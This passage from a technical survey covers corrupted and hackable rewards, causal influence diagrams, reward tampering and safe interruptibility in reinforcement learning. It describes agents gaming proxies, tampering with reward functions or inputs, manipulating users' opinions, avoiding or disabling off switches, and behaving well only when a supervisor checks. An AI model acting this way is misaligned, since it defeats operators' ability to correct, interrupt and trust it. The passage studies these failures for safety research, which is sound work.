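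Knowing that a state is safe is even more valuable, since one safe observer outweighs any number of risky ones. But it has to come from people who checked the sensor by some other means, and if they are wrong, the agent will trust the false report. Moya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about verifiers. They prove that the training record alone cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without also sacrificing correct ones. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers to get correctness labels from outside the record. In their experiments, even partial audits reduced errors and raised correctness.

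The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that a state's corruption never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if either assumption fails, for example if the agent builds a delusion box around itself.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward is smooth, so that the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, and that corrupt states break this rule more badly than uncorrupted ones. It requires neither a known $q$ nor known safe states. The algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with those that break the rule most badly, until the remaining states satisfy it. On a small grid where the observed reward was falsely 11 in two corners and 6 or 7 in the neighbouring states, an ordinary agent earned a true reward of 48. An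 agent using the algorithm earned 64, the same as one that saw the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes compared with about 31,000.

The guarantee of optimal behaviour also requires that some optimal policy avoid all corrupt states, although the agent still reached 64 on a second grid that did not meet this condition. The larger difficulty is choosing a distance measure, which requires already knowing how fast the true reward can change. A false reward that rises gradually toward its peak would pass the test.

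### Proxy rewards that cannot be hacked

Designers often know that their reward is only a proxy for what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, a policy change that raises the proxy's value can never lower the true value.

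"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms.

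That second proxy is safe only if the robot's policies are deterministic. Suppose the robot can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.5 each. Their proxy values are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1, so the proxy is hackable.

The main theorem shows that this always happens. Consider any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts:

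$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If each policy is a point with these counts as coordinates, a reward function corresponds to a direction in which value increases. When two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other, and in an open set of policies that step can stay inside the set. Restricting the policies to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones doesn't rule out such a step, because those sets also contain open sets.

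For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. They find one by gradually rotating the true reward's direction until two policies that it ranked differently become tied, stopping before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or tie them.

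The same paper extends the main theorem from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. An agent that plans with an imperfect model of its environment will also rank some pair of policies the wrong way round, unless the model preserves the whole ranking. The paper also gives a condition that rules out large reversals. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the condition requires the model's transition probabilities to be accurate to about one part in 10,000 to rule out any reversal in which the two policies' values differ by more than the maximum reward for one step, both in the model and in the true environment.

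The theorem of Skalse and colleagues supports their conclusion that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, but not their further conclusion that such functions are therefore not safe to optimize. A rounding error in one reward is usually enough to make a proxy hackable, and the two policies that prove it may differ trivially in value or be ones that no training process would find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

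Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced it with a definition based on a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy has to be correlated with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. They proved that for any policy $\pi$ that takes no state-action pair outside the base policy's range,

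$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy, and $r$ is the correlation. The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It equals 1 if the pairs the new policy visits are, on average, twice as frequent as under the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound falls to −0.25 and doesn't guarantee an improvement.

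In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, unrestricted training produced cars that blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could flow freely. The true reward, which penalizes commuting time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Training with a penalty on $\chi^2$ instead raised it to −1,150. As with $q$ above, someone has to measure the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour to know the correlation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the new definition and proves that a proxy corrected with its method is not hackable under that definition.

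Another approach is to optimize the proxy only up to a point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of methods that use a proxy to select a model's outputs, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. There is therefore a single best strength, but finding it requires some information about the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule for MDPs from the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. The rule kept the true reward from declining in all of the paper's experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

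## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

The guarantees for corrupted and proxy rewards depend on quantities that designers rarely know, such as the number of corrupt states or the correlation between a proxy and the true reward. To draw a causal influence diagram, a designer only needs to know which variables can affect which others. Simple tests on the diagram then show which variables a reward-maximizing agent could have a reason to influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out these tests in *Agent Incentives* for an agent that makes a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy.

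### The diagram and the model behind it

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, utility nodes for what the agent maximizes, and chance nodes for all other variables. An arrow into a chance or utility node means one variable can directly affect another. An arrow into the decision node means the agent observes the variable before choosing.

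The diagram contains no numbers. A full model adds a function for each node except the decision, and this function computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and an independent random input. The agent's policy supplies the decision's function. Many different models fit the same diagram. With a full model, one can also calculate the effect of an intervention by setting a variable to some value, ignoring the arrows into it, and recomputing everything downstream with the same random inputs.

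### Four incentives and their tests

All but one of the tests depend on which observations are useful to the agent. An observation is useful if it can still provide information about a utility node downstream of the decision when the agent already knows its other observations and its decision. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, but a known variable in the middle of a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C blocks it. Where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C, information passes only if the agent knows B or one of its effects. Deleting the arrows from useless observations into the decision gives a trimmed diagram.

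| Incentive for a variable X | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it observed X before deciding | After adding an arrow from X to the decision, X is a useful observation |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | The trimmed diagram has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it chose how X is set | The trimmed diagram has a directed path from X to a utility node |
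| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of X | The full diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first two with a program that predicts the grades of university applicants. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attended, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The program observes gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Only high school is a useful observation, so the trimmed diagram has a path from race through high school to the prediction. Every optimal policy may therefore respond to race, although the program doesn't observe it. Race has no value of information here, because it would add nothing useful to what the program learns from the school. If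 the university hides the school from the program, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information, so the program would use any input that correlated with race.

A response incentive can also be desirable. Designers want an agent's decision to respond to its shutdown button.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that a variable that fails the test lacks the incentive in every model that fits the diagram. Completeness means that a variable that passes has the incentive in at least one such model, so no test that uses only the arrows could correctly rule out more variables. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot establish one in the actual system, which is why Everitt and colleagues write that the diagram "admits" an incentive.

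### Why the instrumental test is a path

The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive compares two expected utilities under an optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}\,\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U\mid \text{observations}\,\big]$$

The right side is the agent's expected utility. The left side is the expected utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the actual decision kept all its other effects. The incentive exists if the two sides differ for every optimal policy.

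If no directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node, then either no path leads from the decision to X, so the other decision would have left X unchanged, or no path leads from X to utility, so the value of X doesn't affect utility. The two sides are equal in both cases, which proves soundness. Completeness requires only one model for each diagram that has a directed path from the decision through X to utility. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the one before it, and all other utilities are zero. The optimal decision is 1 and earns 1, but the agent would earn 0 if X behaved as though the decision had been 0.

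Predicting behaviour requires both halves of the path. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had defined an earlier concept, the intervention incentive, which required only that the agent would gain from controlling the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

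### A recommender paid for clicks

The second example in *Agent Incentives* is an algorithm that chooses posts for a user after observing a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's influenced opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions determine the clicks. If utility is the number of clicks, every variable has value of control, including the original opinions, which the algorithm cannot change. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to utility.

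A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a numerical example. The algorithm picks five posts in advance, and the user sees each link only after clicking the previous one. The user clicks a link about cats with probability 0.5. They click the first link about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading that post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore get 5 × 0.4 = 2 expected clicks, while five cat posts get about 0.97, so the algorithm shows panda posts. If the user instead had the opinions they would have after seeing cat posts, the panda posts would get only about 0.66 expected clicks. The difference between 2 and 0.66 is the instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

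Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the influenced opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to utility. The panda posts are now worth 0.66 and the cat posts 0.97, so the algorithm shows cats and gives up about half of the real clicks it could have had.

The prediction must describe the original user, without the effect of earlier posts. One can train the model on posts shown one at a time, but as noted in the comment, this leaves far less data, and a platform can hardly infer a person's original opinions from their past clicks.

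Even with a perfect prediction, the algorithm may change opinions as a side effect, for example when every available post changes them. Armstrong and Gorman give an example that is harder to dismiss, in which a game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The player loses, overrates the sword and buys one. The designers respond by computing the agent's utility from the player's original ranking of the swords. But the match also teaches the player about the game, and this knowledge still affects the predicted purchases. If the opponents who distort the ranking also teach lessons that raise purchases, the agent will choose them anyway and act as if it were manipulating the ranking. Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it, and added "instrumental" to the name to make this clear.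 A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, for predictable side effects.

### Two kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applied the path test to wireheading. A corrupt reward MDP records the states in which the reward is wrong, while the paper's diagrams show the path by which an action makes it wrong. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes its reward or the feedback that trains this program. A self-driving car would be tampering with the program's inputs if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

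The running example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent crosses the user's tile. Two other tiles let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, a path leads from the agent's action through the next reward function to the next reward.

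#### Scoring the future with today's reward function

In current-reward optimization, an idea that the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent scores every imagined future state with the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function at step $t$, the agent at step $k$ replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

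Changing a later reward function no longer raises the score directly. The agent may still have an indirect incentive to change it, depending on how it predicts its own later actions.

If the agent expects to follow whatever reward function it has at a later time, the diagram contains a path from its current action to its later reward function, then to its later action, and on to a later state and that state's score. This gives the agent a reason to protect its present reward function. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

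If the agent instead plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, that path disappears from the diagram, and the agent has no reason to block a correction or alter the function. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and then collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to seek the correction, so if the user stood out of its way, it would keep collecting rocks. Work on safe interruptibility uses the same kind of planning for agents whose actions an operator overrides.

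These conclusions depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Rewards must depend only on the state, not on the reward function in place at that time. For the agent that anticipates its later behaviour, the reward function must also carry no information about future states. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

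#### Reward functions outside the agent's influence

The other approach bases utility on something the agent's actions cannot affect. In direct learning, this is the reward function the user has in mind. The agent never observes it and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative, so in the grid it goes straight to the user. Everitt and colleagues note that the same incentive could lead an agent to interrogate people by force. The designers must also specify how corrections depend on what the user wants, because the agent never sees the true reward and so cannot learn this relationship from experience. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

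A counterfactual agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and waiting. It can estimate this function from experience, as long as people would react the same way in the imagined case. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the actual reward function. But it may ignore corrections that the user would not have made under the safe policy, and these may well include corrections of mistakes the agent has just made.

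Everitt and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, so that an agent learns its reward function in one of these ways while planning as if the learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process if it goes wrong.

#### Falsified inputs

In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Protecting the reward function doesn't help, because the function still works as designed but receives false information. In theory, a reward function that receives the complete history can give reward only for the exact sequence of actions that completes the task, but anyone able to write that function could program the actions directly.

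The more practical proposal builds on Hibbard's idea of defining utility on the agent's model of the world. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input instead of the camera image. A model trained to predict future observations has to keep track of the real diamonds, because the agent can later remove the fake ones.

The agent may then have an incentive to influence the model itself. Suppose the model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would now reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may have an incentive to preserve its old model, while one that plans as if the model will stay the same has no incentive to influence it. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent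 can still gain by entering them. None of these designs helps if the user has specified the wrong task.

### Objectives that leave out a path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, found a common pattern in these proposals. The designers choose some variables that the agent should not use as a means, and compute its utility as if it had not influenced them. If $Z$ stands for these variables, $a$ for a candidate action and $\bar a$ for a default action, the agent maximizes

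$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{a,\;Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

This is the utility when the agent takes $a$ but $Z$ develops as it would have after $\bar a$. Since $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on $a$, no path leads from the action through $Z$ to this utility. Two examples are predicting clicks from original opinions and current-reward optimization.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes. If the agent's utility is calculated as if the person stays on the path, the short way appears to be worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river anyway, even through an accidental push by the agent, the agent takes the short way. A penalty for pushing would work just as well here, but the method is meant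 for variables such as political beliefs, for which nobody can write down the right reward or penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. Their method makes the agent safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but removing the incentive could not eliminate the drift, because preferences changed even when the recommendations were random.

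The designers also have to know what value $Z$ would have taken after the default action. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific effect, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Choosing which variables to treat as delicate is an ethical decision that the designers cannot read off the diagram.

### From one decision to many

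The tests in *Agent Incentives* cover one decision. One can apply them to an agent that acts repeatedly by assuming a policy for all later decisions and treating those decisions as chance nodes, but the answer then depends on the policy assumed. Several decisions are harder to analyse because the best rule for one may depend on the rule for another. For example, writing a note is useful only if the agent will read it later. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses an older definition of this dependence, strategic reliance, to analyse problems with several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gave the first complete test of value of information for several decisions, in diagrams where one can optimize the decisions one after another, but left instrumental control incentives to future work.

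Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used the path test to design MONA, a training method for language models. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on the states and rewards of the current step and every later step. A MONA agent optimizes only the current step. Its reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, and this judgement must not depend on what happens afterwards. The theorem states that the agent has control incentives on the current state, reward and approval but none on later states and rewards.

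In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code, judged by separate, high-quality tests. MONA still leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and the agent cannot learn a good long-term plan that the overseer fails to recognize. When approval depended on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return.

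Other recent work uses the diagrams to define concepts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Wrong graphs, weak incentives and imperfect agents

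All these results depend on drawing the right graph, and data about the agent's behaviour may not reveal a mistake. Suppose a variable X always copies the agent's decision, and utility equals X. The correct diagram has a path from the decision through X to utility. A second diagram has one arrow from the decision to X and another from the decision to utility. Both diagrams predict the same probabilities for every policy, but only the first admits an instrumental control incentive on X. To distinguish them, someone has to change X while leaving the decision alone.

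Designers who are unsure whether an arrow belongs in the diagram can safely include it, because an extra arrow never removes a path. But a diagram with too many arrows can't be used to rule out any incentives. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the relevant arrows because they built the agent and its objective. This answer is good for the inputs of a reward program but weaker for a user's opinions. They also concede that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams.

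The path test also does not distinguish honest influence on people from manipulation. A recommender that wins clicks by informing users well and one that wins them by enraging users both work through users' opinions, so removing the path removes both kinds of influence. The test ignores the size of an effect too, so it treats a variable that could add a thousandth of a click the same as one that could double the total. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls this kind of analysis descriptive and instead measures whether the incentives a designer installs change behaviour. In an experiment with 240 runs of two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success.

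Finally, the definitions refer to optimal policies, and an agent without an incentive to manipulate may only be indifferent to manipulation. If two posts have the same predicted clicks and one of them inflames the user, showing either is optimal, so the objective does not favor the harmless one. A trained network may also pursue something other than its training objective. *MONA* acknowledges that its method removes the incentive reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, but that a model may still carry out such hacks because of a "character" it acquired in other ways.

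## Safe interruptibility

An operator who interrupts an agent during training also changes what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one job, a trip is worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The owner only wanted to keep the robot dry and still considers the outdoor job more important. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable the switch instead.

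### Interruptions as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should take over the agent's choice of action for a while and leave the environment alone. To the learning algorithm, it then looks as if the agent had chosen a different action itself. Their interruption scheme has three parts. The function $I(h)$ determines whether to interrupt after history $h$, for example because the operator has pressed a button or the robot is close to a cliff. The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ determines what the agent does then, such as stopping or backing away. The number $\theta_t$ limits how reliably the agent obeys at step $t$. Together they turn the agent's own policy $\pi$ into an interruptible one:

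$$INT^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

$\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, so with $\theta_t = 0.9$ the agent ignores one press in ten. An agent that always obeyed might never finish exploring. If the operator stopped a robot every time it approached the door, for example, the robot would never find out what is outside. The definition therefore allows the agent to disobey early on but requires $\theta_t$ to rise to 1.

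A policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{INT}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

This is the formula for strong asymptotic optimality, except that the interrupted agent produces the history $h_{<t}$, while the value $V^\pi_\mu$ is calculated as if there were no interruptions from step $t$ onwards. The weak version requires only that the gap vanish on average. An agent with this property may be interrupted thousands of times and still come to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

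### Why the best interrupted policy fails

An agent that maximizes its reward by taking interruptions into account is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In state $s_1$, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in $s_1$, while action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action a would again give a reward of 1, but the operator interrupts the agent and forces it to take b, which gives a reward of 0.

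Without interruptions, always choosing a is best. Its value, leaving out the normalizing factor, is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. If $\theta$ is at least 0.5, the agent loses its reward in $s_2$ at least half the time. Even if it earned the full reward at every later step, the value would be at most

$$1 + 0.5\times 0.5 + \frac{0.25}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

Always choosing b has value $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. The policy with the highest actual reward therefore stays in $s_1$, where nobody interrupts it. Its value is 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum at every step, so it fails even the weak version. A safely interruptible agent keeps going to $s_2$, even though it earns less reward by doing so.

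### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification. Its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there. In the example, the Q-values in $s_1$ are 2 for $a$ and $0.9 + 0.5\times 2 = 1.9$ for $b$, so $a$ remains the higher-valued action however often the operator intervenes.

The theorem requires the usual conditions for convergence, including a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and enough exploration despite the interruptions. One of Orseau and Armstrong's solutions is to explore with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state and set $\theta$, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, to $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The agent then explores without being overridden with probability at least $cc'/n$. These probabilities add up to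 infinity, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. With $c' = 1$, it ignores an interruption with probability $1/10$ on the hundredth visit and $1/100$ on the ten-thousandth.

Sarsa fails because its update uses the action the agent takes next. When the operator forces b in $s_2$, the low value of b lowers the estimated value of going to $s_2$. Sarsa ends up with the values of the interrupted policy and learns to avoid $s_2$. Safe Sarsa changes only the next action used in the update, which it draws from the agent's own policy even if the operator has just forced a different action.

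Both results require the learner to record the interruption as an action it took. In the warehouse example, a person picks the robot up, which the robot records as something that happens outdoors, so Q-learning would learn to stay inside just as Sarsa would. To prevent this, the owner would have to bring the robot in by remote control, so that it records the forced action "return without a box" and does not change its estimate for "carry a box".

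### A universal agent that tolerates interruption

Some writers on AI risk had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a counterexample. AIXI was unsuitable because it can stop exploring too early, so they adapted Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which keeps exploring in ever rarer bursts of random actions. They proved that the adapted agent is weakly safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments with

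$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{1}{\log(t+1)}$$

The original agent starts a burst with probability $1/t$. This is so rare that $\theta_t$ could rise only as $1 - 1/\log\log t$, and after a million steps the agent would still ignore 38 per cent of interruptions. The adapted agent starts bursts with a probability of about $1/(2\sqrt t)$ and at that point ignores only about 7 per cent. However, it explores for about 12,000 of the first million steps, compared with about a hundred for the original agent.

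The bursts still take up a vanishing share of the time, so they don't affect the average. It is harder to show that a false belief will eventually be exposed despite the interruptions. In Lattimore and Hutter's proof, some burst eventually exposes such a belief by chance. Here the burst must also get through the necessary $\tau$ steps without an interruption, which has probability at least about $(1/\log t)^\tau$. This bound eventually stays above $t^{-1/4}$, so the chances of exposing the belief add up to infinity and the original argument still works.

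The comparison with $t^{-1/4}$ holds only "eventually", which for $\tau = 10$ means from about step $10^{93}$ onwards. The proof allows for an operator who interrupts at every opportunity. A real operator would interrupt less often, but the theorem gives no useful bound for that case either.

### What the property leaves out

The guarantee holds only in the limit, so before then a safely interruptible agent may avoid its operator as much as any other agent. It also never prepares for an interruption, because it acts as if nobody will interrupt it. If a robot's owner switches it off at two every morning, the robot should put down its load beforehand, but a safely interruptible one has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled interruptions need a completely different solution. They assume that the reward function is correct, and they leave open whether methods that search directly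 for high-scoring policies can be made safely interruptible.

A more serious gap is that safe interruptibility removes one reason to prevent interruptions but gives the agent no reason to keep them possible. If a robot's shortest route happens to cut the cable to the stop button, the robot takes that route. The definition also allows any interruption rule $I$, including one under which the operator stops pressing the button because the agent has misled them.

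MIRI presented the result in 2016 as one piece of corrigibility, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it. The term "interruptibility" has since acquired a more demanding meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses it to mean that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It also calls for developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. A Q-learning agent could be safely interruptible in the 2016 sense and still fail this standard completely.

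### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, one of them can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the rear one. The cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to do so when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to when there is snow on the road.

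Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this. The original definition doesn't apply directly, because what is optimal for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions. First, the agents must keep trying every combination of state and actions while $\theta_t$ rises to 1. Second, given the current value tables, the state and the actions, the next update must not depend on $\theta_t$.

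Q-learners that observe everyone's actions can meet both conditions. Each learner stores a value for every combination of actions, and a given combination has the same result whether a car or the person in it chose to brake. But with ten cars and five actions each, a learner's table needs almost ten million entries per state.

Learners that track only their own actions are not safely interruptible, even in a game with a single state. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions occur with probability $\theta_t$ and force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent already prefers 1 and explores with probability ε, the first agent earns 1 from playing 0 with probability $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta_t)$. For ε = 0.1, this probability is 5 per cent without interruptions and 0.5 per cent with $\theta_t = 0.9$, so interruptions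 change the value the first agent learns for playing 0.

The remedy is to tell every agent when an interruption occurs anywhere and to discard those steps. This works because the interruption here depends only on the situation before the outcome. If operators interrupted only when the cars reached a certain junction, discarding those steps would make the cars learn as if the junction didn't exist. El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that interruptions can still affect which of several stable patterns of behaviour the agents settle into, because interruptions make the agents visit some states more often than others. They left neural networks to future work.

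### Which algorithms ignore an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) includes interruptions in a more general model, the modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with an added rule $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out when an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$. The rule can describe an interruption, a worn motor or a safety filter. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

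An agent can adapt to such a rule by steering toward states with fewer overrides or by changing its policy so that the rule leaves it alone. Langlois and Everitt showed that whether an algorithm adapts depends on the equation it tries to satisfy, and not on whether it is on-policy or off-policy, as earlier experiments had suggested. Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Both algorithms solve equations in which $P_A$ does not appear, so if they try every action in every state often enough, they converge to the optimal values for a world without overrides. Ordinary Sarsa takes future overrides into account but not an override of its current action, and in some environments its equations have no solution. Evolution strategies, which vary a policy and keep the variants that score well, use only the total reward and so adapt in both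 ways. This gives an unfavourable answer to part of the question about policy search.

Their main experiment gives an example of full adaptation. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and a tenth of the time it gets the other option. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

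Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, exploited the flaw everywhere and were repeatedly caught, for an expected return of $0.9\times(-3) + 0.1\times 1 = -2.6$. Ordinary Sarsa also exploited the flaw but chose the simulation, where nobody checks, for 0.6. Behaving well in reality would have given an expected return of 1.8. Evolution strategies behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for 2.7. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite having the lowest return, because their behavior lets the supervisor see that something is wrong with the reward.

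They also ran two small grid tasks from earlier work. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might stop it on the way to its goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

| Algorithm | Return with oversight | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −2.6 | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | −2.6 | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
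| Ordinary Sarsa | 0.6 | Disables it | Avoids |
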